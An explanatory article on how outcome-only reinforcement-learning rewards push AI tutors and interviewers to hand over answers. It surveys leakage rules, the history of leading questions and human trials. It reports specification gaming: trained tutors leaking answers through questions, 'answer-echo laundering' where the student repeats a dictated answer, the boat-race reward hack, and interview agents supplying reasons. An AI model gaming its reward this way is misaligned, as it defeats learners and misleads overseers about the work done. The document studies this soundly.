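# Outcome-only rewards in tutoring and interview dialogues, and why the agent learns to supply the answer

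## How a dialogue agent is trained on the result of a conversation

Conversational agents are programs that hold a dialogue with a person. Current ones run on large language models, which write text one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time. Developers often refine such an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a formula gives each attempt a number, the *reward*, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. For an agent that tutors or interviews people, a simple choice is to reward only how the conversation ends, for example whether the student then solves the problem. But the agent can often get that result by supplying the answer itself, and then the student has done none of the reasoning that the conversation was for. Most experiments on this failure concern mathematics tutoring. In interviewing, the similar failure is that the agent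 supplies the words it was supposed to draw out of the other person.

For example, a student has to find the price of a $50 jacket after a 20 percent discount and then another 10 percent off the reduced price. The student adds the two discounts, takes off 30 percent and answers $35.

In one version of the conversation, the tutor replies that the discounts apply one after the other, so 20 percent off $50 leaves $40, and 10 percent off $40 leaves $36. The student writes down 36. In another version, the tutor asks what the jacket costs after the first discount, and the student works out $40. The tutor then asks which price the 10 percent discount applies to. The student tries $50, gets $35 again, realizes the price has already changed by then, takes $4 off $40 and writes down 36.

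A reward based only on the final answer gives both conversations full marks, even though the tutor did the work in one (*telling*) and helped the student do each step in the other (*scaffolding*). Real dialogues are seldom this easy to classify.

### The training loop

An agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing what to say next. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, given the conversation so far. The program composes a reply by drawing tokens according to these probabilities, and training changes them. An *episode* is one complete training dialogue, from the first turn to the reward.

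Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) built a tutor this way in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. Each episode starts from one maths problem. Either the student opens with an attempt or the tutor opens by asking for one, chosen at random. The dialogue ends when the tutor writes an end marker or the two sides have taken 16 turns in total.

The student in these episodes is also a language model, called a *simulated student*. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and chose problems that it solved unaided in between 1 and 60 percent of attempts. On average it got about 25 percent of them right, while the model that was to become the tutor got 66 percent, so the tutor often had an answer to give. Students are simulated because training takes more conversations than a school could provide in the same time. One training run covered about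 a fifth of 10,000 problems with eight dialogues on each, or about 16,000 conversations in two days, for about $400 of computing.

The simulated student's weights, the numbers that store what a model picked up in its own training, stay fixed throughout, so it does not learn in the ordinary sense. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) explain in *The Assistance Dilemma* that its state of knowledge is whatever the transcript in its input enables it to do. "The student learned" therefore means that the student model answers correctly more often with the conversation in its input than without it. This is a much weaker sense of learning than when a child learns percentages. The simulation is realistic in one respect, which Macina and colleagues stress. They gave their student model no character to play, so its mistakes are real and not acted.

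When the dialogue ends, the program computes the reward. In the 2025 system, it samples eight full solutions from the student model, because the output varies between samples, and calculates the share with correct final answers, called the *solve rate*. If six of the eight answers are correct, the solve rate is 0.75.

The last step uses the score at the end of a conversation to change how the tutor talks. The usual method is *group-relative policy optimisation*, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on maths problems. The tutor holds several separate dialogues on the same problem. Training then makes its turns in a dialogue more likely if that dialogue scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below.

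Suppose eight dialogues about the jacket leave the student with solve rates of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.375. The method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The two best dialogues get an advantage of about +1.33, the two worst about −1.33, and the two in the middle get zero. Every token the tutor wrote in a dialogue then receives that dialogue's advantage. The update excludes the student's turns because only the tutor is being trained.

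This assigns credit imprecisely. If a tutor asks an excellent question in its second turn and gives away the answer in its fourth, and the dialogue ends above average, training makes both more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. When every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward has no effect, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. So if all eight jacket dialogues ended with a solve rate of 1, four by telling and four by scaffolding, an update on that group would favour neither. Any preference for telling has to come from groups in which telling succeeds more often than scaffolding.

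The method also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The starting model matters a good deal, partly because of these limits and partly because training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, so a tutor that never asks questions is never rewarded for asking them.

### Rewarding the result or the turns

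The reward in the jacket example is an *outcome-only reward*, which the program computes only from the result at the end. A *process reward* scores the quality of the turns, for example by checking whether the agent asked instead of told.

Outcome-only rewards have worked very well on tasks where only the answer matters and a strange method of reaching it does no harm. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model to reason by rewarding it for correct final answers and for presenting its reasoning and answer in a fixed format, without constraining how it reasoned. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

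Outcome-driven training also avoids the need for full demonstrations of long tasks, which are expensive to write and, for many tasks, impractical for people to write at all. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for the turn to outcome-driven training. Tutoring data is very scarce. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Google's report on its LearnLM-Tutor model, found only four openly available datasets of human tutoring, all with serious limitations, and added that the field also had no good measure of success. A solve rate is at least a measure, and a program can compute it thousands of times a day without a teacher.

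Process rewards can carry more information than outcome rewards. *DeepSeekMath* compared rewarding the final result with scoring each step of a solution, and stepwise scoring trained the better model. In dialogue research, the scorer is usually an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the conversation and scores or accepts it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues prompted one to check whether the tutor had revealed too much and whether its messages were short and natural. The judge ran after the last turn, when the solve rate was also measured, but its output still counts as a process reward because it depends on how the tutor behaved during the conversation. An LLM judge can make errors that an answer key cannot. DeepSeek declined to use learned reward models, outcome-based or process-based, for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit their errors during large-scale training.

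### Why chat models already lean towards answering

Developers normally train a tutor from a chat model, which already tends to give answers readily. Macina and colleagues give two causes for this tendency. First, the text from which models initially learn contains many questions followed directly by answers. Second, in preference training, people (or a model standing in for them) compare replies, and the chat model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge a single reply by how helpful it is at that moment, so a question that would prove useful only three turns later looks unhelpful.

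DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with a template that set out the same division of labour: "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it."

Experiments outside tutoring support the point about single replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that preference training leaves models answering directly even when a clarifying question would serve the user better. They trained a model by simulating how the conversation would continue after each candidate reply and rewarding the reply according to the eventual result. On a document-writing task, this raised the model's interactivity score from 0.46 to 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the same base model when prompted to ask questions. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the reward included a judge's rating of interactivity. Their comparison of two rewards based on the same mixture of measures is more convincing.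 Scoring the simulated conversation that followed a reply led to better documents and more interaction than scoring the reply alone. The habit of answering directly therefore seems to depend on how much of the later conversation the reward takes into account.

Instructions only partly stop a model from supplying the answer. The Google team tried prompting first and got inconsistent results, which they attributed to how deeply the earlier training had set the model's behaviour. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told their tutors never to reveal the answer, but a judge found that the untuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still revealed it in 61 percent of dialogues.

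Newer models hand over the solution less often. In the 2026 experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5 percent of dialogues and Qwen3.8-27B in 9 percent, with no special training as tutors. The two papers' figures can't be combined to show a trend, because their tests differ greatly. The small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handed over the solution in 29 percent of dialogues in the first paper and 93 percent in the second. Models do differ within the 2026 test, however, so a strong tendency to give the answer is common among chat models but not a fixed property of them.

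### Gaming the reward, and the dilemma underneath

Supplying the answer to earn the reward is a case of *specification gaming*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. It gives the example of a student who gets marks for correct homework by copying a classmate's answers, and so learns nothing. The paper places the fault in the specification of the task and not in the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. The same act can therefore be gaming in one setting and good work in another. When DeepSeek's model states the answer to a competition problem, it is doing what its designers wanted.

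Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps does not automatically prevent it from exploiting the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

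A tutor can't simply withhold all help that gives something away, for a reason teachers knew long before language models. In 2007 the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named it the *assistance dilemma*: a tutor can give so little help that the learner stays stuck, or so much that the tutor does the work for them. Macina and colleagues summarise the tension by saying that information from the tutor makes learners quicker and more accurate, while holding it back makes them produce their own solutions and draw on what they already know. Without some help, the student with the jacket would have gone on getting $35. Human teachers both give and withhold help. In the tutoring transcripts behind TutorMoments, a benchmark that Macina and colleagues used, tutors told the student the answer or solved the problem jointly with them in roughly 29 percent of their moves.

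Tutoring is valuable for what the student thinks and interviewing for what the interviewee says, but the agent can produce a substitute for either. Suppose a company wants to know why people stop using its budgeting app. The agent asks a user, who replies that they don't really know, they just stopped. The agent then asks whether the notifications were annoying, and the user says, "Yeah, probably." The transcript now contains a reason, so an agent rewarded for interviews that end with a stated reason would receive the full reward, even though the reason came from the agent. Wu and colleagues observe that people sometimes begin a conversation with only an imprecise idea of what they need, and someone in that position can easily accept a ready-made formulation.

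Macina and colleagues suggest that rewarding what users can do on their own may carry over from tutoring to any agent that should build up a person's abilities. Interviews differ from tutoring because the interviewee is not acquiring an ability and the interviewer can only guess at what the interviewee thinks. A maths tutor can often work out the answer, so any answer it gives away is likely to be correct, and an answer key can confirm it. If an interviewer guesses wrong and the interviewee agrees anyway, the transcript contains a false answer attributed to the interviewee, and there is usually no key to check it against.

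## What counts as giving the answer away

A tutor *tells* when it states the answer or leaves the learner only a trivial step to reach it. Researchers measure telling as *answer leakage*, usually the share of dialogues in which a judge finds that the tutor told. It is easy to identify when a tutor states the answer, but someone has to decide which steps are trivial, and the people who build tutors have used quite different standards.

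### Rules for the judge

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let their LLM judge decide much of what counted as giving the answer away. They told it to reject a conversation if the tutor gave the full answer at the start, revealed all the key steps in one message without involving the student, or walked through the whole solution without "engaging the student meaningfully". The tutor could confirm sound reasoning, correct mistakes and explain a point in more detail if the student didn't follow. In the prompt's sample verdicts, one tutor passes by asking which technique suits an integral and letting the student propose integration by parts. Another fails by answering a question about a limit with only the number 5.

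Almost any judge would get those two right. But the prohibitions mostly concern pace and participation, so a tutor that gives the solution in small pieces, and lets the student say something after each, doesn't clearly break any of them.

Macina and colleagues wrote a stricter rule, *no handover*: the tutor must not provide the solution, either word for word or by reducing the remaining work to a triviality. Their judge rejects a dialogue if the tutor does any of the following:

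- states the final answer in any form, even inside a question, before the student has written it;
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything;
- lays out the complete path, so that the student only has to do arithmetic or repeat what the tutor wrote.

Phrasing a hint as a question doesn't excuse it. If the tutor asks "what do you get when you factor out x?", the judge must treat it as telling the student to factor out x. The tutor may still ask guiding questions, narrow the possibilities, recap the student's own steps and demonstrate on a different example. A judge that rejects a dialogue must quote the offending turn.

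The tutor may not name the method before the student has made an attempt. Under the tutor's instructions, a guess or a description of a dead end counts as an attempt, but "how do I do this?" does not. In the scaffolded version of the jacket conversation, the tutor began by asking what the jacket costs after the first discount, which presupposes the key idea that the discounts apply one after the other. This hint was allowed because the student had already tried and got $35. If the tutor had opened the conversation with the same question, the judge should have rejected it.

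*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) also considers what the tutor is permitted to reveal. It defines *pedagogical leakage* as the unauthorised disclosure of the answer or of a decisive calculation. The definition also covers hints that narrow the learner's search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step. The platform first selects one of five *disclosure contracts*, which set how much the tutor's reply may reveal, so the same sentence can be a leak in one lesson and allowed in another. The examples in the right-hand column apply the contracts to the jacket.

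| Contract | What the tutor may do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Ask for the learner's next step of reasoning, without giving numbers or a procedure | "What would you work out first?" |
| A1 | Point to a subgoal or a distinction, without the decisive calculation | "Do both discounts come off the same price?" |
| A2 | State a concept without applying it to the quantities in this problem | "A percentage is always a percentage of some amount." |
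| A3 | Name a local procedure and leave the learner to carry it out | "Take the 10 percent off the price you have after the first discount." |
| A4 | Give a worked answer, with authorisation for this problem | "$50 less 20 percent is $40, and $40 less 10 percent is $36." |

The A3 hint is a useful test of the other two rules. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' judge would very likely allow it. Macina and colleagues' criteria give no clear result, even after the student has made an attempt. At that point the tutor may name the method, but may never lay out a path that leaves only arithmetic. The jacket problem contains one real idea, so naming the method is practically the same as laying out the path. The two are easier to tell apart in longer problems.

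### Questions that carry the answer

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with little or no penalty for leaking often took shortcuts, such as asking the student "2+3=?". If 5 is the answer to the whole problem, a search of the tutor's messages for the answer would not find it, because the tutor never wrote it. Whether the question gives the answer away depends on the learner and the skill being taught. It does for an algebra student, who finds the remaining step trivial, but not for a six-year-old learning to add, for whom that step is the entire exercise.

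Teachers have long done something similar. In *Reinventing the Wheel*, Ellerton, Vaiyavutjamai and Clements (2012) reprint a lesson that the American educator David Page described in an 1850 book. A boy named Charles had to work out how many sheep a man kept in one pasture, given that one-third of them equalled three-quarters of the eight sheep in his other pasture. The teacher asked whether he shouldn't first find one-fourth of eight, whether that wasn't two, whether three-fourths wasn't then six, and so on up to eighteen, and Charles agreed each time. When Page asked whether Charles could now do the problem alone, the teacher promptly began the same questions again. On the third try, Page and Charles both waited, until the teacher lost patience and supplied the first step.

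The teacher supplied every number in that solution and made every decision about what to calculate next. Page called the habit "drawing out", although Charles evidently had no knowledge for the teacher to draw out. The lesson is still a dialogue in which the pupil takes part at every step, so a judge that looks for participation could pass it.

The French mathematics educator Brousseau (1984), in *Le rôle central du contrat didactique*, named this failure the *Topaze effect*, after a play by Marcel Pagnol. Topaze, a schoolmaster, is dictating the phrase *des moutons* ("sheep") to a weak pupil. The plural *s* is silent in French, so a pupil has to know some grammar to write it. When the pupil keeps failing, Topaze begins to pronounce the *s*, saying *moutonsses*. The pupil could now write it by ear, so a correct spelling would no longer show any knowledge of plurals. For Brousseau, the meaning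 of a pupil's answer depends entirely on what the teacher has left for the pupil to do. He attributes the problem to the teacher's position rather than to incompetence. The teacher has to get a right answer from the pupil but may not simply dictate it, so the cues become more and more transparent.

Some leading sequences don't go that far. *Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) uses the education researcher Terry Wood's distinction between *funnelling* and *focusing*. A funnelling teacher asks questions that follow the teacher's own route and limit how students can reply, while a focusing teacher builds questions on what the students are thinking. In the jacket example, a funnelling tutor would ask for 20 percent of 50, then 50 minus 10, then 10 percent of 40. The student would do three correct calculations without making any choices. A focusing tutor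 might ask why the student added the two percentages.

Macina and colleagues describe their treatment of questions as a scoring rule for this boundary, and they instruct their tutor to leave the student "the decisions, not just the calculations". Funnelling and telling still differ in degree. A funnel of five questions can leave a hard calculation at each stage, which gives practice to a learner who has never done such a calculation. It becomes telling when the questions remove what the exercise was meant to practise. Ellerton and colleagues warn that a sequence that leaves one learner nothing to work out may still leave work for another. They cite six ninth-grade algebra classes in Thailand whose teachers habitually followed a demanding question with a string of easy ones. Both top-stream classes improved and kept some of the improvement, while the other four ended up close to where they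 started. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions, but it is a reason not to judge a transcript without knowing who the learner is.

Plato's *Meno* contains a famous chain of leading questions. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks a slave boy, who has never studied geometry, for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says four feet, but sees that this would give sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates then draws three more squares next to the first, adds a diagonal to each, and asks whether each diagonal cuts its square in half and how many halves lie inside the square that the diagonals form. The boy agrees, counts the halves, and points to the diagonal as the answer. Socrates maintains throughout that he has only asked questions and taught the boy nothing.

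The two halves of the conversation deserve different verdicts. In the first, the boy gives his own wrong answers and discovers with fairly little help that they are wrong. In the second, Socrates draws the diagonal, which is the one idea the problem requires. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' criteria would probably pass the whole dialogue because the boy takes part throughout. Macina and colleagues' criteria would allow Socrates to introduce the method after two failed attempts, but the boy then only has to count halves, which looks a good deal like "only arithmetic", so their judge ought to reject the dialogue. Socrates breaks Kadir's contract A0 but arguably keeps to A3.

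Socrates' defence that he only asked questions depends on a theory of knowledge. Brousseau (2002), in *Theory of didactical situations in mathematics*, points out that the Socratic method permits anything short of the teacher giving the answer, so it has to assume that the student already had the knowledge or is constructing it alone. Plato's Socrates thinks the boy is recollecting what his soul once knew. Without that assumption, the fact that Socrates only asked questions doesn't show that he didn't supply the answer. Even Socrates adds that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that he will come to know the matter properly only if someone asks him about it many times and in many ways.

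### Guesses, worked examples and strong hints

Suppose the student with the jacket writes "36?" with no working, and the tutor confirms it. The tutor has not told the student the answer, since the number appeared in the student's message first, and Macina and colleagues' instructions count even a guess as an attempt. But the student may have understood nothing. In what Brousseau calls the *Jourdain effect*, a teacher treats an ordinary response as a sign of real knowledge to avoid admitting failure. The name comes from the Molière character who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose. Ending the lesson there would be a mistake, because the tutor could find out whether the student understood by asking how they got 36.

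Repeated confirmation can still give the answer away. If the student tries 40, 30, 35 and 37, and the tutor replies each time that the price is higher or lower, the student can find $36 without thinking about discounts, even though no single reply reveals much. Kadir's threat model includes learners who collect partial disclosures over several turns, so one of the system's checks covers the conversation so far as well as the latest reply.

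A complete solution to a different problem is harder to classify. For example, the tutor might work out the price of an $80 coat after 25 percent off and then another 20 percent off the reduced price, getting $60 and then $48. Macina and colleagues' judge accepts such demonstrations, though the tutor's instructions reserve them for a student who has genuinely tried and still can't produce any attempt. Kadir treats an *isomorphic example*, one with the same structure as the target problem, as a special mode that needs the platform's permission.

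The argument for allowing a similar worked example is that the student must still recognise the method and apply it to the original problem. Brousseau (2003), in *Glossaire de quelques concepts de la théorie des situations didactiques en mathématiques*, gives the argument against. Pupils who have failed once expect a second chance at the same thing, so they look for the resemblance and reuse the solution they already have. They have worked out what the teacher wants but may not know why the solution fits. The coat example is open to this objection because the student can replace the numbers line by line. If the tutor instead took 25 percent off the coat and then added a 10 percent sales tax to the reduced price, the student would have to notice that both problems involve a percentage of a changed amount. The tutor would not have given the answer away, because the student would still have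 a real step to do.

Strong hints on the problem itself form a continuum. Brousseau describes a teacher who chooses easier and easier questions, all leading to an answer fixed in advance, and reserves the term Topaze effect for the point at which the target knowledge disappears completely. Nothing in a transcript marks that point. Macina and colleagues give two examples close to it, in which a student has to continue the sequence 2, 6 by tripling. One tutor says that tripling 2 gives 6 and asks what to do to 6. The other asks what the second term is and what the problem says to do to get from one term to the next. Both students reach 18 without the tutor saying it. Macina and colleagues present the first as telling and the second as guiding, because the first tutor applied the rule once and left the student to copy it. For a student who already knows what tripling is, the two hints differ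 very little.

### When the learner asks for the answer

Sometimes the learner types "just give me the answer". Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor has instructions never to reveal it, and Macina and colleagues' tutor may not state it before the student reaches it. Kadir allows a worked answer only if an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy permits one for that problem, and the learner's own request does not count as permission. In tests, Kadir's system rejected all 20 claims of special permission made by learners and all 20 permissions with the wrong scope.

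A student who has struggled for an hour and one who hasn't started can type the same words. Brousseau notes that failing pupils are especially likely to ask, and that the more precisely a teacher explains what to do, the less the teacher can tell from the result about what the pupil has learned. But Brousseau's paradox also applies to the pupil, who would end the teaching by refusing all information from the teacher.

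Kadir's arrangement makes sense for a school, where someone other than the learner sets the exercise. It is harder to defend for an adult studying alone, who has no instructor to grant permission and may have sensibly decided to look at the solution and move on. A shopper who wants the price of the jacket isn't a learner in the relevant sense. A platform could write a policy for either of them, but it would still be making the decision for them.

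Making permission explicit reveals a less obvious mistake, which is failing to give the answer directly when allowed to. In 20 trials where the tutor was authorised to give the answer, the underlying model gave it directly in only 14, and the system had to substitute a prepared answer in the other six. A judge that checks only whether the tutor gave the answer away would not flag the model's six original replies. It is clearer to judge separately whether the tutor gave the answer and whether it had permission, because a tutor that provides an authorised worked solution has given the answer but done nothing wrong.

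### The agent's words or the learner's steps

All three rules mainly examine what the tutor wrote. The alternative is to examine which steps the learner produced. The two tests often agree, as they do for Charles and his sheep, but a dialogue can pass either one and fail the other. The lucky guess passes the first and fails the second. The reverse happens when the tutor gives the answer but the student still does all the reasoning. Suppose the tutor says that the jacket costs $36. The student objects that 30 percent off makes it $35, goes back over the problem, and explains that the extra dollar is 10 percent of the $10 that had already come off.

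Looking at the learner's steps seems closer to what matters, but it is easy to do badly. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a conversation with one of their trained tutors as a good example of guiding without giving the answer. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and got 9, and the student must find what the squaring key would have shown. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks for its value. The student writes 81. The tutor then says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks what the answer should have been. The student writes 81 again, and the tutor congratulates the student on working it out independently.

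The answer is also wrong. The original number was 81, so the squaring key would have shown 81², or 6,561. If 81 had been correct, though, a crude version of either test would have passed the dialogue, because the student wrote the number before the tutor called it the answer, and it appears twice in the student's turns. But the student only did one multiplication, after the tutor had done all the reasoning that led to it, and then repeated the result.

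Macina and colleagues encountered the same trick while developing their system. The tutor supplies the answer and has the student repeat it, and they call this *answer-echo laundering*. They responded partly by having a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student did independently. Their correctness rules for the tutor also prohibit *dictated speech*, in which the tutor asks the student to repeat content the tutor supplied.

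A learner's step should therefore count only if the learner made the decision behind it, and a judge has to read what the tutor wrote beforehand to know that. Telling can then be defined more exactly, in terms of the steps the exercise is meant to make this learner take. The tutor has told if, before the learner takes those steps, it states the answer or supplies so many of them that the rest are trivial for that learner. By this definition, the tutor that stated $36 told, the one that confirmed a guess did not, and the calculator tutor would have told even if its arithmetic had been right. The definition does not settle whether the learner did the reasoning.

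People applying a definition of this kind still disagree. Kadir had three raters judge 240 tutor outputs for leakage. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

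## Whether being told the answer harms the learner

Telling learners the answer harms them only if it leaves them less able than guidance would have. If a tutor says that the jacket costs $36 and the student then solves the next discount problem alone, the tutor has saved some time and done no harm. Only experiments with people can show how often that happens, because a simulated student's weights never change. Ideally, researchers would tell some learners the answers, guide others, and later test everyone without help. Most researchers have instead compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't, then looked at how the first group used it.

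### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two kinds of AI tutor on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, pupils reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised on problems, and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to three conditions that differed only during practice. Some classes had just their textbook and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot called GPT Base, and others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with safeguards.

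An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the prompts. GPT Base was told to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT Tutor was told to ask for the student's own work before helping, to reveal as little as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

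Pupils without AI averaged about 28 out of 100 in practice. GPT Base raised this by 14 points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam, pupils without AI averaged 32. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored about 5 points (17 percent) lower, while GPT Tutor made no detectable difference.

Pupils who could get answers ended up less able than those who got hints, but being told the answers may not explain the whole gap. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time, whereas GPT Tutor had the solutions in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked whether wrong answers had misled the pupils, but copying explains their results better. GPT Base's errors of logic lowered marks on the practice problems but had no detectable effect on marks for the matching exam problems, and its arithmetic errors had at most a weak one. Pupils who were reading the solutions should also have caught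 bad arithmetic more often than bad logic, but the two kinds of error lowered practice marks about equally.

GPT Tutor wasn't especially strict. It could give the next step as a hint, and its prompt for a problem about parallel lines included a suggestion to start by asking what the pupil knew about the slopes of such lines. Macina and colleagues' judge might well reject that question because it names the key idea before the pupil has tried anything. A tutor can apparently give away a fair amount without lowering exam scores. But GPT Tutor's pupils learned no more than pupils with a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that they had tested one tool with fairly simple prompts and that much more work was needed on long-term learning.

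### Trials with newer chatbots and other skills

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave their chatbot, GPT-5, the solution to every problem to avoid wrong answers. American adults, some of whom had the chatbot in a sidebar, worked through a series of fraction problems and then did three more without it. In the first experiment, the chatbot group solved 57 percent of the final problems and the control group 74 percent.

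That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could meet that requirement by asking the chatbot. The second experiment used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six points, 71 percent against 77, among 585 people. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76 percent against 89.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. This gap may not come from the difference between telling and guiding, because the participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group. They can hardly have learned fractions from a chatbot they didn't use, so they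 were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and a similar difference may separate the hint-seekers from the answer-seekers. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems.

The control group received answers too, because the screen showed participants in both groups the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. So these experiments largely compared getting an answer instead of making an attempt with getting one after a failed attempt. Getting the answer after a failed attempt left people better able to work alone.

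*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin found a larger loss among 52 software developers. Developers randomly assigned an AI assistant during a learning task scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it, and had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but developers had again chosen for themselves how to use it.

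A larger trial had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several of these trials, reports that this one had 211 participants and that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the chatbot to explain concepts. Students who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

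The task may explain much of the difference. The students had to learn facts and concepts that they could hardly have worked out for themselves, so a chatbot that explained them served as a textbook and didn't take over a step they were meant to practise. Contractor and Reyes' March 2026 draft attributes part of the benefit to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

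An AI tutor can also harm learning without giving students the answers. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. Students may have done less of everything else. This result is little evidence on whether telling students the answer harms them, but it is a reason not to blame telling for every loss that follows the introduction of a chatbot.

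Scores achieved with help are a poor measure of what people have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI advice finished with 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without it. The people who had received advice had no reliable advantage when they later played alone, and those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it.

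### A physics tutor that learned when to tell

The chatbot trials mostly concern whole answers, but a tutor can also tell the student one step and ask for the next. Cordillera, a dialogue tutor for introductory college physics that VanLehn, Jordan and Litman described in 2007, chose between asking and telling about 260 times per student. It could *elicit* a step, for example by asking which principle would give a rock's velocity, or *tell* it, by naming the definition of kinetic energy and writing out the equation. The dialogue continued from the same point either way. A human operator matched students' replies to a menu of expected ones but made no teaching decisions.

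Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010), in *The More the Merrier?*, used reinforcement learning to make the choice. The reward was the normalised learning gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student actually made between a pretest and a post-test:

normalised learning gain = (post-test − pretest) / (1 − pretest)

A student whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has a gain of 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. This reward depends only on the outcome, but the outcome is measured by testing the student after the tutoring, so telling the student the answer could raise the reward only by teaching the student something.

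The researchers used recorded dialogues with 64 people rather than a simulated student. In those dialogues, Cordillera had made its choices at random. For each physics skill, the researchers estimated how each choice in a given situation affected what happened next, and calculated which choices led to the highest expected gain. The resulting policies were quite intricate. The one for the definition of kinetic energy depended on how difficult the step was, how densely the tutor had been using physics terms, and how wordy it had been. Under this policy, the tutor would elicit in five of the eight possible combinations, tell in one, and do either in two.

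In *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter*, Chi (2009) describes the first set of learned policies, called DichGain, which used a cruder reward of +100 for students with high gains and −100 for those with low gains. The 37 students who worked with DichGain learned no more than those who had received random choices. Chi suggests two possible reasons: students were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the learning method had limitations.

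For the next study, Chi trained a set of policies called NormGain, using the gain itself as the reward and letting the method choose from 50 features of the dialogue instead of 18. Chi also trained a deliberately bad set, InvNormGain, by reversing the reward. Students were randomly assigned to one set or the other, and 57 finished. The average normalised gain was 0.49 with NormGain and 0.31 with InvNormGain, compared with 0.30 for DichGain and 0.28 for random choices in the earlier studies. On post-test scores adjusted for the pretest, the NormGain students scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the InvNormGain students.

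The better and worse tutoring policies both elicited about 76 percent of the steps overall, but they differed in which steps they elicited.

| Skill | Steps elicited by NormGain | Steps elicited by InvNormGain | Adjusted post-test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of work | 100% | 0% | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| Spring potential energy | 89% | 54% | 0.63 and 0.51 |
| Weight law | 50% | 70% | 0.64 and 0.54 |
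| Conservation of total mechanical energy | 48% | 65% | 0.74 and 0.63 |
| Change of total mechanical energy | 0% | 53% | 0.53 and 0.47 (not significant) |

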